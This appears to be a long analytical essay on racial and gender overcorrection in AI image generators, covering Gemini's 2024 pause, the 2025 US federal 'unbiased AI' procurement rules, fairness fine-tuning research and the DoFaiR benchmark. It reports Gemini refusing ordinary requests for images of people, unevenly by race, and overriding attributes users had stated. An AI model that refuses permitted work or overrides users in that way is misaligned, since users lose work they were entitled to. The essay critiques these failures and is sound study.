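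Making a generator refuse more requests can also make overcorrection look solved. Suppose a generator answers 100 requests for historical scenes and gets someone's race wrong in 30. If its developer then makes it refuse 60 of those requests, chosen more or less at random, the number of wrong pictures falls to about 12. But the generator still gets about 30% of its pictures wrong, and users now receive about 28 correct ones instead of 70. Only an audit that counts refusals separately would reveal this. Google's pause was the extreme case, since Gemini stopped generating images of people altogether.

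Raghavan notes in his post that all language models "hallucinate", or make things up. This is a weak excuse for the first fault, because hallucinations are unplanned errors, whereas Google deliberately tuned the feature towards variety and then failed to limit where the tuning applied. The Decoder mentions a related defence, that historical accuracy isn't what generative AI is for. That would be fair if the user had asked for an alternative history, but someone who asks for a photo of a German soldier in 1943 fairly clearly wants the real history.

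### How much is known about the mechanism

Google confirmed that it had tuned the feature for variety, that the tuning lacked exceptions, and that Gemini refused too many requests. Google did not explain what the tuning involved. Engineers often use "tuning" to mean further training of a model, but OpenAI had used it to mean rewording ChatGPT's system prompt, and Google could have meant either or both.

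Outsiders proposed several mechanisms. The Decoder wrote that Google "appears" to rewrite prompts much as OpenAI did. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, told The Washington Post that Google might be adding ethnic terms to prompts without showing the user. She also suggested that the software might generate more pictures than it displayed and rank those with darker-skinned people higher, which would leave the prompt unchanged.

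The most detailed account came in March 2024 from Mike Solana of Pirate Wires, a publication hostile to Google's politics. Citing unnamed employees, he reported that Gemini passed each image request to a smaller language model that Google had trained to rewrite prompts. The smaller model turned a request for an auto mechanic into several prompts, each specifying a different ethnicity, which were then sent to the image model. Google has not confirmed this.

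Hidden prompt rewriting is still the most likely explanation. It was easy to implement, a competitor had been doing it for months, and Solana's sources describe a plausible design. But the pictures alone can't confirm this, because an image model fine-tuned for variety could have produced the same ones, and Gemini, unlike DALL·E 3, didn't show users any rewritten prompt. The programmer John Carmack, quoted in The Decoder, thought companies should publish such rules and stand behind them, but suspected that many were ashamed of theirs.

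### Two different failures at Meta

Meta's image generator, Imagine, made errors similar to Gemini's. On 1 March 2024, Axios reported that Imagine drew Black popes when asked for a group of popes, and a group of Asian women when asked for people in American colonial times. The prompts didn't specify a race, but the context more or less determined it, and the images didn't match.

A month later, on 3 April, Mia Sato of The Verge described what looked like the opposite problem. She tried dozens of times to get a picture of an Asian person with a white partner or friend, using prompts such as "Asian man and white wife". The generator drew the races she asked for only once. It usually drew two Asian people.

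Overcorrection does not explain Sato's result, even though it shows someone of the wrong race as the other pictures do, because no diversity rule would turn a mixed-race couple into a same-race one. Sato had stated both races, and the generator failed to follow her prompt. The most likely cause is that one person's attributes spread to the other, as happened with DALL·E 3's Asian-looking violinist. An image model is probably more prone to this if most of the couples in its training pictures look alike.

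Someone who sees only one wrong picture can start by checking whether the prompt named the attribute. If it did, the image model probably failed to follow instructions, though a crude prompt-rewriting step might also have replaced the user's word. Running the prompt again helps, because an intervention meant to create variety should produce errors spread across several groups, while Sato kept getting the same wrong result. The rewritten prompt, if available, is better evidence. If it still specifies an Asian man and a white woman, the image model made the mistake.

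The most decisive test is for the developer to run the same prompts with the fairness intervention switched off. Any errors that remain come from the model itself rather than the intervention. In terms of the distributions defined earlier, overcorrection comes from a badly chosen *q*, whereas Sato's couples most likely came from *p*. Weakening a diversity rule in response to her article would therefore probably not have fixed the problem.

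### Politics, context or haste?

Conservative critics saw the Gemini pictures as proof that AI companies were too "woke" and racist against white people, as The Decoder reported. Their best evidence is that Gemini refused requests for white couples more often than requests for Chinese or Black couples. If the system had only handled context badly, it should have refused all three about equally often. Raghavan denied that Google had meant to refuse any group, and that may well be true. Staff could have treated requests for white people as more likely to have a racist purpose, and the model could then have generalized this to requests for ordinary couples. Even so, a political assumption would have affected the product. The historical pictures are weaker evidence of bias, because no one at Google is likely to have had a diversity goal that called for Black Nazi soldiers.

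Writing in Time that February, Mitchell blamed Google's poor application of ethical AI rather than ethical AI itself. She argued that Google had failed to think through who would use the feature and for what. Her account is close to Google's own and explains the images of Vikings and the Founding Fathers well, but it doesn't explain the lopsided refusals.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin told a gathering of programmers in early March that the company had "definitely messed up", mostly by not testing thoroughly. Haste probably explains why the faults reached the public, but it can't explain why they existed. OpenAI had already published a warning about the risk, so it was known in the industry. A few dozen prompts about popes, soldiers and statesmen would have revealed the problem.

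Other critics thought that the outcry drew attention away from ordinary stereotyping. In Baum and Villasenor's test, DALL·E 3 depicted "successful" people as uniformly young, white and male. The results appeared within weeks of Google's pause and caused no comparable scandal, which supports these critics. They are probably right if the measure is the number of pictures affected, since far more people ask for successful people than for wartime German soldiers. But when a model's default is stereotyped, users can still ask for someone else, at least when the model follows instructions. Users whose stated or implied requests Gemini overrode or refused often couldn't get the picture they wanted by asking for it.

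These readings are compatible. Google made a value judgement about variety, applied it without exceptions and tested it too little. The refusals suggest that some of its staff's assumptions about race also influenced Gemini's behaviour.

### The executive order of July 2025

The political reading became US federal policy on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). He said that day that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order covers only what federal agencies buy. According to its preamble, the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market.

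The order's first example is Gemini, which it does not name. According to the preamble, one "major AI model" changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings because its developer had trained it to put DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) ahead of accuracy. Google admitted that it had tuned Gemini for variety and that accuracy had suffered, but described the loss of accuracy as an oversight rather than a choice. The order's other two examples are a refusal to celebrate the achievements of white people and a claim that nobody should "misgender" a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Users had posted very similar answers from Gemini in February 2024, so all three examples may come from Gemini.

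Agencies may buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, *truth-seeking*, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, *ideological neutrality*, forbids it to manipulate responses "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

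The order's truth-seeking principle covers the German soldier fairly well, provided that a request for a picture counts as a request for factual information. It doesn't help with "a doctor", because no fact determines that doctor's race. That case depends on the neutrality principle, which is hard to apply. The order's definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Read strictly, this would forbid even a correction that raised the share of Black doctors in pictures from 2% to the real 6%. A developer could reply that matching the profession serves accuracy, which the truth-seeking principle requires, but the order doesn't settle the question.

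The order's exception for visible judgements is more useful. It would be much more likely to cover DALL·E 3's visible rewrites than DALL·E 2's hidden additions, so the order partly achieves what Carmack wanted.

The order's binding part, however, doesn't cover image generators. It defines a language model as one that produces "natural-language responses" and leaves other kinds of AI to later guidance. A product like Gemini also contains a language model, so the rules could still apply to an instruction telling that model to diversify the people in images, though not necessarily to an image model that Google had fine-tuned for the same purpose.

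### From the order to contracts

Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies spend and buy, 120 days to write the guidance. Its director, Russell Vought, issued it three weeks late, on 11 December 2025. The guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), set up two levels of disclosure.

At the first level, every agency that buys a language model must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a system card, help materials for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. At the second level, agencies can request more if the planned use calls for it, including system prompts, details of content filters, results of bias tests, and any changes a reseller has made to another company's model. A hidden diversity instruction falls under this optional level,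 so a vendor could meet the minimum requirements without revealing it. A vendor could also choose to describe the instruction in its system card, as OpenAI partly did for DALL·E 3.

Agencies are to use the guidance "where practicable" for tools that generate images or voices. Vought gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement rules. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

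The Interior Department acted early. Its procedures, *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McInerny and Brandon, 2026), signed in January, require vendors of language models to give officials enough information to judge compliance. The Department of Housing and Urban Development also issued an instruction, according to a department notice.

The Department of Energy followed with stricter requirements in a letter dated 8 May 2026, which shares the memo's main title. It made a standard clause mandatory in new contracts and warned that non-compliance could end them. It also asked for bias testing, including "prompt-pair" analysis, in which an evaluator sends two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the group they mention, and compares the answers. Comparing a request for a white couple with a request for a Black couple would have exposed Gemini's refusals at once. The department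 excluded the contracts under which outside organisations run its laboratories, because it found the policy too complex to apply to research for now.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, published a first draft of its AI clause on 6 March 2026 and a revision on 17 June, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The final version took effect on 19 October. The content of the neutrality principle changed from one document to the next.

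| Document | Neutrality rule names DEI | Exception for judgements the user requests or can see | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Language models |
| Budget office memo, December 2025 | No | Yes | Language models; image tools "where practicable" |
| GSA first draft, March 2026 | Yes | No | All AI systems |
| Energy Department letter, May 2026 | No | Yes | Purchases in which AI is a main function |
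| GSA final clause, October 2026 | No neutrality rule | None needed | Products in which a language model is a material feature |

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was the strictest on fairness interventions and would have covered image generators directly. It dropped the exception for visible judgements, so a company would not have been exempt even if it openly told users how it varied race. The draft also barred AI systems from refusing requests under the vendor's own discretionary policies. That would have addressed Gemini's second fault, along with many refusals unrelated to race.

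Little of this survived in the final clause. It requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual prompts accurately and objectively, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It also drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. The government may still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the agency planned to put the clause into its main schedule of contracts on 6 November.

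The Pentagon, by contrast, kept the ideological language. Its January 2026 AI strategy rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers, according to Defense One (2026). In a speech reported by Air University, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the days of "equitable AI" over. On 20 October, the department's head of contracting policy sent buyers templates for applying the two principles. Harper (2026) notes in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance is mandatory but each part of the department can adapt the wording to its own purchases and risks.

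### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about the neutrality rule is that nobody knows what it forbids. A Brookings commentary raises the question of what freedom from "ideological dogmas such as DEI" means in practice. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but says of GSA's final clause that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. After Hegseth ordered benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days, a critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asked what objectivity would mean for an assessment of an adversary's intentions.

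The administration responds in the order itself, which directs the budget office to avoid being too prescriptive and to let vendors comply in different ways. That flexibility helps vendors who want to experiment, but it also gives officials more room to decide afterwards what counts as ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that an official could still try to coerce a vendor under the final GSA clause, though he thought its shorter text left less opportunity for this than the drafts had.

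No developer can guarantee every output, and some critics doubt that vendors can comply at all. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, argues that language models have no mechanism for determining what is true, which overstates the problem because current models can look up sources and check an answer against them. Resellers have even less control than developers. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that a trade coalition told GSA that contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", and that Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold platforms responsible for those models.

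GSA largely conceded the first point when it asked only for reasonable efforts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, responded to the change with "Hallelujah" and saw it as a sign of how unworkable the original requirement had been. GSA conceded less on the second point, since the main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause.

Hickok also objects that the rules are too weak. She points out that vendors supply their own test results, though GSA has partly addressed this since her article by gaining the right to run its own tests. She also complains that reports of bad output go to the vendor, which has an interest in ignoring them. This is only partly right, because Vought also requires agencies to set up their own way for staff to report violations. Her criticism that agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent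 practicable" still holds. Elon Musk's company xAI signed an 18-month agreement in September 2025 to supply its chatbot Grok to agencies, so that contract could run until March 2027 without the new terms.

Hickok also uses Grok as her main evidence that the government applies the principles selectively. A coalition that included her own organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had told the budget office that Grok repeated claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and talking points of Holocaust denial. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". As of March 2026, Hickok found no sign of such repercussions, and agencies were expanding their use of Grok. If images of a Black Founding Father are a problem because they are historically inaccurate, chatbot output that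 casts doubt on the Holocaust is at least as much of a problem.

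## Fine-tuning diffusion models towards a demographic target

Google never explained what its "tuning" of Gemini involved. It may have trained the image model itself to show more varied people. Research on open models shows how such training works, and why it could change a person's gender or race even when the prompt already determines it. Shen, Du and colleagues introduced an early and influential method in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023; presented at ICLR 2024). They worked with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, so their numbers don't describe current products.

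### How the training works

A diffusion model generates a picture by predicting and removing noise step by step. Its text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which its U-Net uses to predict the noise. The same model produces the same picture if the prompt and the random numbers stay the same, so researchers can compare a model before and after training picture by picture.

The usual ways of fine-tuning on human preferences compare individual pictures, and this doesn't work well for demographic bias. As *PopAlign* points out, one picture of a male doctor isn't biased; the bias appears only across many pictures. Shen and colleagues therefore train on batches:

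1. The model generates *N* pictures from one prompt, and a classifier estimates the probability that the largest face in each picture belongs to each group.
2. Software draws *N* group labels at random from the target distribution. It pairs labels with pictures so that the total distance between the classifier's probabilities and the labels is as small as possible.
3. Averaging over all possible draws gives picture *i* a most likely label *tᵢ* and a confidence *cᵢ*, the share of draws in which it receives that label.
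4. Training changes the model so that the classifier becomes more likely to assign each picture its label.

The quantity that training reduces in the last step is the alignment loss:

L_align = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[cᵢ ≥ C] × (−log hᵢ(tᵢ))

Here *hᵢ(tᵢ)* is the probability the classifier gives to picture *i*'s target group. The bracketed term is 1 if the confidence reaches a threshold *C* and 0 if it doesn't, so pictures whose label could easily have been different don't count towards the loss. If the target is "woman", a picture adds about 3.0 to the sum when the classifier gives the face a 5% chance of being a woman's, and about 0.9 when it gives a 40% chance.

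On its own, this loss could ruin the rest of the picture. The full loss has two more terms:

L = L_align + λ_img L_img + λ_face L_face

The image term L_img penalises differences from the picture that the original model made from the same noise, and L_face keeps faces close to photographs of real faces. In the gender experiment, the image term's weight λ_img is 8 for a picture that already has its target gender. For a picture that has to change, it is 1.6 outside the face and 0.32 on the face, so the training penalises changes to a face 25 times as strongly when the picture already has its target gender.

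Shen and colleagues also had to change how training computes its updates. Each denoising step feeds into the next, so an exact calculation multiplies the effects of many steps together, and the products become huge and erratic. In a test of the exact method, the loss had not fallen after 1,000 rounds. It fell once they dropped these products by treating each step's input as fixed.

### A batch of 20 men and 4 women

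Suppose a batch of 24 pictures shows 20 men and 4 women, and the target is 50/50. The smallest change that reaches 12 women is to assign the target "woman" to the 8 men whose faces the classifier scores as least clearly male. The other 16 pictures keep their gender.

Because the labels come from random draws, only some of the 8 pictures count in this round. Shen and colleagues set the threshold, *C*, to 0.8 in their gender experiment. A random draw of 24 labels includes at least 10 women 85% of the time, but at least 11 only 73% of the time and at least 12 only 58%. So 6 of the 8 pictures pass the threshold. Once a batch contains 10 to 14 women, the loss no longer pushes any picture to change gender.

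Suppose the prompt is "a medieval pope" and all 24 pictures show men. The calculation assigns the target "woman" to 12 of them, and 10 of those pass the threshold. The push toward the target is stronger than in the first batch because the model correctly showed every pope as a man. The image term does little to prevent this, since its weight is lowest on the faces that have to change.

The error comes from using the same target for every prompt, so that *q(a|x)*, in the notation used earlier, is the same for every *x*. The prompt affects which pictures the model makes, but not the distribution from which the software draws the labels. The mathematics would also allow a developer to train on "a pope" or "a male nurse" with a target of 100% men. Someone would then have to decide the right target for each kind of prompt, which a single 50/50 target avoids.

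Shen and colleagues trained on job titles without any historical context, so they did not deliberately push images of popes towards demographic parity. But the training changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so it could also alter images of popes, depending on how far the change spreads beyond the training prompts.

### Results when the prompt leaves gender and race open

The main experiment used the prompt "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person", with 1,000 occupations for training and 50 others for testing. Training took about 48 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. Shen and colleagues mostly left the original weights unchanged and trained a small add-on to the text encoder. They tested with 60 to 160 pictures per prompt and with classifiers not used in training.

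The paper's bias score is the average difference between groups' shares. For gender, it runs from 0 to 1, and the batch of 20 men and 4 women would score 0.67, the same as the original model's average. For the four racial categories, the maximum is 0.5.

| Model | Gender bias | Racial bias |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Trained on gender only | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Trained on race only | 0.74 | 0.12 |
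| Trained on both | 0.16 | 0.09 |

A gender score of 0.16 corresponds to roughly 14 people of one gender and 10 of the other. Some of the remaining bias is due to chance, because even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.10 with 60 pictures per prompt. The improvements are large, and an automatic measure of how well the pictures matched their prompts stayed at 0.39.

The racial target is less neutral than it looks because it depends on how people are grouped. Shen and colleagues used four categories: Asian, Black, Indian, and a merged category of white, Middle Eastern and Latino people, because classifiers could not reliably distinguish some groups. An equal target therefore gives the merged category 25%, the same share as Indian people. OpenAI's list for DALL·E 3, by contrast, counted white people twice.

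Training on some traits can also shift others. After training on gender and race together, the share of people whom a classifier labelled "old", meaning about 39 or over, fell from 20% to 15%. Shen and colleagues corrected this by adding an age target of 25% old, which brought the share to 24.8%. But they applied that target to every occupation, including "senator", for which the original model had drawn only older people. Nearly all real US senators are over 40, so for this occupation the original model was closer to the facts than the target.

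To see how far the effect spread, they also tested 40 occupational captions from a web dataset, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." Gender bias fell from 0.60 to 0.32, and racial bias from 0.39 to 0.30. The training reduced bias even on prompts unlike those used in training, though less than on the templated ones, especially for race.

Shen and colleagues present this spread as a strength, which it is for philosophers. But one of the 40 captions is "Unification minister attends peace forum", which strongly implies an East Asian person because unification minister is a South Korean cabinet post. The bias score treats this caption like the others, so it would be best if only a quarter of the ministers looked Asian. An evaluation that assumes every prompt leaves race open will count overcorrection as an improvement.

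A later test found a smaller benefit. In *EquiSteer*, Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on eight strongly stereotyped professions, with 1,000 pictures each. The fine-tuned model raised the share of women among CEOs from 3% to 19% and the share of men among nurses from 1% to 21%. On average, the less common gender's share was 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 40 for the original model. In the same units, Shen and colleagues had reported a fall from about 34 points to 12. The choice of professions and a different prompt template probably explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. Gaintseva and colleagues were also proposing a rival method.

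### Did the fine-tuned model still obey stated attributes?

The original evidence is thin. Shen and colleagues used the original and fine-tuned models to generate six pictures for each of 19 prompts written by real users, and the lead author looked through them. The fine-tuned model's pictures closely resembled the original model's, apart from some unnatural skin, noisier cartoons and a less recognisable Snoop Dogg.

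Each model generated 36 pictures for a prompt asking for a painting of a "woman". None from the fine-tuned model showed a man. That is reassuring, but zero errors in 36 pictures is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8%. The prompt is also easy. "A male nurse" would be harder, because the model's default already conflicts with the request. The fine-tuned model also drew more Asian women, but not more Black or Indian women.

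Gaintseva and colleagues ran a larger test, with 300 pictures for each combination of a stated gender and a profession. They report that most methods did well when the prompt asked for a woman. Prompts for men were harder, and their own method kept the stated gender in those more often than the fine-tuned model did. This doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the errors, since the original Stable Diffusion might also have generated pictures of women for "a male nurse".

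Fine-tuning could also distort any of these counts by changing the classifier's label without changing the person. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the U-Net instead of the text encoder, the model sometimes produced faces that the classifier labelled as one gender and a human viewer saw as the other. They therefore recommend training only the parts that process language. Extending the training to sports and personal descriptions also seemed to produce more faces that blended male and female features.

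### Fair Diffusion steers without retraining

Earlier in 2023, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, had proposed a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Ordinary guidance, as described earlier, exaggerates the difference between a prediction that uses the prompt and one that ignores it. Fair Diffusion adds another term at each step:

predicted noise = ε(z) + s × [ε(z, p) − ε(z)] + γ(z, e)

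Here *z* is the noisy picture, *p* the prompt, *s* the strength of ordinary guidance, and *e* a set of extra instructions. The last term, γ, steers towards one description and away from another, such as towards "female person" and away from "male person". A lookup table lists the concepts that need correction. If the software detects one in a prompt, it picks a direction at random, with 50/50 odds or any others the user has set.

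Friedrich and colleagues generated 250 pictures for each of more than 150 occupations. In both the male-dominated and female-dominated groups, the median share of women was within four points of 50%, though some occupations missed the target. "Dishwasher" was one problem, because the word also means a machine. In the later comparison by Gaintseva and colleagues, Fair Diffusion averaged 17 points from parity, compared with 26 for the fine-tuned model, but it overshot for pilots, 74% of whom were women.

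Fair Diffusion can also override a prompt. It chooses a direction at random, regardless of any description of the person in the prompt, and applies it regardless of what the picture would otherwise have shown. Friedrich and colleagues list it as an advantage that the instruction is "independent of the input prompt", because the software then doesn't need to understand language. A table entry for "firefighter" could therefore also affect "a male firefighter" or "a London firefighter in 1900".

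The main practical difference is how easily someone can find and correct such an error. In Fair Diffusion, a reviewer can read the table to see which concepts trigger steering and with what odds. Deleting an entry stops the steering for that concept. A developer can check whether the intervention caused a mistake by setting γ to zero and reusing the same noise, which produces the picture the user would have received without steering.

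Fine-tuned weights contain no such list, and there is no rewritten prompt to read, so someone who wants to know whether the training affected popes has to generate images of popes and count how often each group appears. Switching off the whole intervention is easy if the developer keeps the add-on as a separate file, as Shen and colleagues did in their release, but much harder if a company merges it into the model and discards the original weights. Limiting the intervention to some prompts requires additional software to decide whether to use the add-on for each prompt.

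One version of the method by Shen and colleagues would make it fairly simple to debias only some prompts. It trains five "soft tokens", strings of numbers that the software places before the prompt as if they were words, and leaves the text encoder unchanged. This reduced gender bias to 0.24, compared with 0.23 for the version that changes the text encoder. A product could add the tokens to "a geologist" but not to "a medieval pope".

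One advantage of fine-tuning is that it adds little or no computation when a user requests a picture, whereas steering needs extra predictions at every step. Another is that it also affects occupations nobody listed. Shen and colleagues' main complaint about Fair Diffusion is that it misses these occupations, but for the same reason it leaves requests for a pope unaltered unless someone adds popes to its table.

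### Later methods and the missing test

Some later work changed the fine-tuning procedure. *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, from the AI company Runway, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on synthetic pictures from prompts combining many ethnicities, genders, ages and professions. Its fairness measure improved by 150% for skin tone and 98% for gender. *LightFair* (2025) adjusts only the text encoder and includes a small check of whether pictures match the gender stated in the prompt. The fine-tuned model generated 20 pictures for each of several prompts, including "male doctor" and "female doctor", and none showed the wrong gender. With 20 pictures per prompt, a true error rate of up to 14% could still have gone unnoticed.

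Much of the research since 2025 avoids retraining, partly because of its cost. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) gives that cost as a reason for adjusting the prompt's numerical encoding during generation instead. Researchers examine side effects more than they used to, but often in ways poorly suited to detecting overcorrection. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (2025) shows that earlier methods changed layouts and backgrounds and could lose details such as a doctor's stethoscope. Gaintseva and colleagues also report an automatic score for how well pictures match their prompts. Such a score is probably a weak test for overcorrection, because a picture of a female nurse still matches most of the prompt "a male nurse".

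The clearest measurement of the harm to attributes stated in the prompt comes from tests of EquiSteer, a method that steers the model's internal activations towards a randomly chosen gender. Gaintseva and colleagues built it in three stages and tested each. The shares in the last two columns are upper limits derived from their published scores.

| Version | Distance from 50/50, gender open | "Female" obeyed | "Male" obeyed |
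|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chosen gender | 17 points | 98% | 88% |
| Also remove existing gender signals | 10 points | 89% | 73% |
| Also check whether the prompt states a gender | 5 points | 99% | 99.5% |

The check measures how strongly the model's activations point towards "male" or "female" at the first denoising step. If the signal exceeds a threshold, the software does not steer the picture. The threshold lies halfway between the typical signals for prompts such as "a photo of a male cleaner" and "a photo of a cleaner". Without the check, stronger steering made pictures fairer when the prompt left gender open but less accurate when the prompt stated it, until at least 27% of the pictures of "male" professionals no longer showed a man. The check almost removed this trade-off.

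The check covers the whole picture, so a stated gender for one person can stop the correction for everyone else. A harder problem is that Gaintseva and colleagues tested it only on stated genders, not on genders implied by context. If almost all the popes in a model's training images are male and almost all the nurses are female, the signal may be similarly strong for both. A threshold on the signal's strength would then be unable to distinguish the Catholic Church's rule that popes are men from a stereotype about nurses.

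*FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) includes one of the few tests of prompts that imply a gender without stating it. Its method removes information about gender from the prompt's numerical encoding and then adds random variation. For "a middle ages blacksmith", "the Pope" and "the King of France", it still drew mostly men, while a method that wrote group labels evenly into the prompts added women. Fu and colleagues conclude that FairImagen respects a strong and justified signal in the prompt. It may also just be a weaker correction, since its fairness score for ordinary occupations still corresponds to an average split of about 72 to 28. Some of the men it drew for these prompts could therefore result from incomplete debiasing.

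Fu and colleagues did not include the fine-tuned model from Shen and colleagues in their comparison. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) states that fine-tuning tends to over-diversify when the context already determines a trait, but its benchmark tests steering and prompt rewriting, not a model fine-tuned for fairness. The claim is plausible, given how the loss works, but no one seems to have published a measurement of how often a fine-tuned model changes a gender or race that only the context implies. Even for stated attributes, the evidence comes mostly from small checks and tests of binary gender.

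Any such measurement would also have to cover more than one guidance strength. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that a correction achieved at one strength may not hold at another. Users of open models can change the strength themselves, so a model that passes at the developer's default could still fail at the strength a user chooses.

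## Benchmarks that count missing and misplaced diversity

Researchers have measured how often adding sentences to the prompt or steering during generation changes an implied gender or race, but nobody seems to have measured this for fairness fine-tuning. The benchmarks pair a fixed set of prompts with an answer key that lists who may appear in each picture. The pictures can be wrong by leaving out groups that should be there or by including groups that shouldn't. A model's score depends heavily on the answer key and on how much weight each kind of error gets.

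### Historical events as an answer key

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, tested image generators on events whose participants are a matter of record. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each entry names an event and a role in it, the group or groups that most people in that role belonged to (the dominant groups), and every group that took part at all (the involved groups). They built the entries in four steps:

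1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, proposed famous events for combinations of a period since 1700, one of six regions and a group that should form the majority. It also named three roles in each event.
2. Software searched Wikipedia for passages about who had filled each role.
3. GPT-4o read the passages and listed the dominant and involved groups, citing the text that supported each answer.
4. Wan and colleagues removed entries without evidence, along with roles whose names already stated that the people were female. They then balanced the rest across regions.

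Two student volunteers checked 130 of the entries and found about 93% of the labels correct. They agreed with each other on every race label. The remaining 7% or so were errors in the benchmark itself, separate from any mistakes the models made.

For each entry, the basic prompt asked for the faces of "the representative people" in the role. Wan and colleagues then tried two additions from earlier research. The first was "from diverse racial groups" (or "gender groups"). The second was the condition "if all individuals can be" a member of the group being depicted "irrespective of their skin color or races", with a similar version for gender. They ran the prompts on DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2. Gemini was unavailable because Google had paused its generation of images of people.

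A classifier called FairFace then found the faces in each picture and assigned each one to one of two genders and one of seven racial groups: white, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern or Latino. Two of the benchmark's scores compare the groups in the picture with the involved groups in the record:

involved-group accuracy = (groups correctly present + groups correctly absent) / all groups

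divergence = (number of groups in the picture − number of groups in the record) / all groups

Suppose the record lists only white people and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian faces. One of the seven groups is correctly present, four are correctly absent and two shouldn't be there, so accuracy is 5/7, or 71%. The picture shows three groups instead of one, so divergence is 2/7, or 29%.

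A third score, dominant-group accuracy, applies the first formula to the most common group. If most of the faces in this picture are white, it scores 7/7. If most are Black, it still scores 5/7, because five groups are correctly not dominant. DALL·E 3's dominant-group accuracy for race fell from 77% to 72% with either sentence, which is worse than it sounds when a picture with the wrong majority can score 71%. (The fourth score, a version of the F1 measure explained below, follows much the same pattern as involved-group accuracy.)

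Divergence has a different weakness because it compares the number of groups without checking which groups they are. A picture in which all the Founding Fathers are Black has a divergence of zero, because the picture shows one group and the record lists one group. Scores can also cancel out when averaged, because they can be positive or negative. If one picture has two groups too many and another has two too few, their average divergence is zero.

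Together, though, accuracy and divergence separate the two kinds of error. Seven times the inaccuracy is the number of wrongly added groups plus the number of missing groups, and seven times the divergence is the number wrongly added minus the number missing. The last two columns of the table give both numbers for DALL·E 3's pictures, calculated this way.

| Prompt given to DALL·E 3 (race) | Involved-group accuracy | Divergence | Groups wrongly added per picture | Groups missing per picture |
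|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64.90% | 18.98% | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| With "from diverse racial groups" | 56.63% | 28.44% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| With "irrespective of their skin color or races" | 56.39% | 31.01% | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| First sentence plus retrieved facts | 68.55% | 14.95% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Second sentence plus retrieved facts | 69.46% | 14.40% | 1.6 | 0.6 |

On average, the sentences added 0.6 to 0.7 wrong groups to each picture and restored at most about 0.1 missing groups. This isn't surprising, since DALL·E 3 was already showing too many groups rather than too few.

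Wan and colleagues report an average increase in divergence of 181.66%. This is the mean of four DALL·E 3 results, which were increases of 50% and 63% for race and 309% and 305% for gender. The gender increases are so large mainly because DALL·E 3's baseline divergence for gender was only 5.22%.

One of the four rows is also doubtful. The published gender scores for DALL·E 3 with the first sentence are identical to those for Stable Diffusion with the same sentence on all four measures, which is almost certainly a copying error. Without that row, the average increase is 139%. The conclusion about gender still holds because the second sentence has its own row, where involved-group accuracy fell from 78.36% to 69.72%.

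### Adding facts to the prompt

Wan and colleagues' remedy, Fact-Augmented Intervention, keeps the diversity sentence and adds an instruction about who was actually there. A language model writes this instruction, either from memory or after reading retrieved Wikipedia passages. With retrieved passages, DALL·E 3's accuracy on race rose above its baseline, as the table shows. Instructions written from memory helped less with race (66.09% and 60.89% for the two diversity sentences) but about as much with gender.

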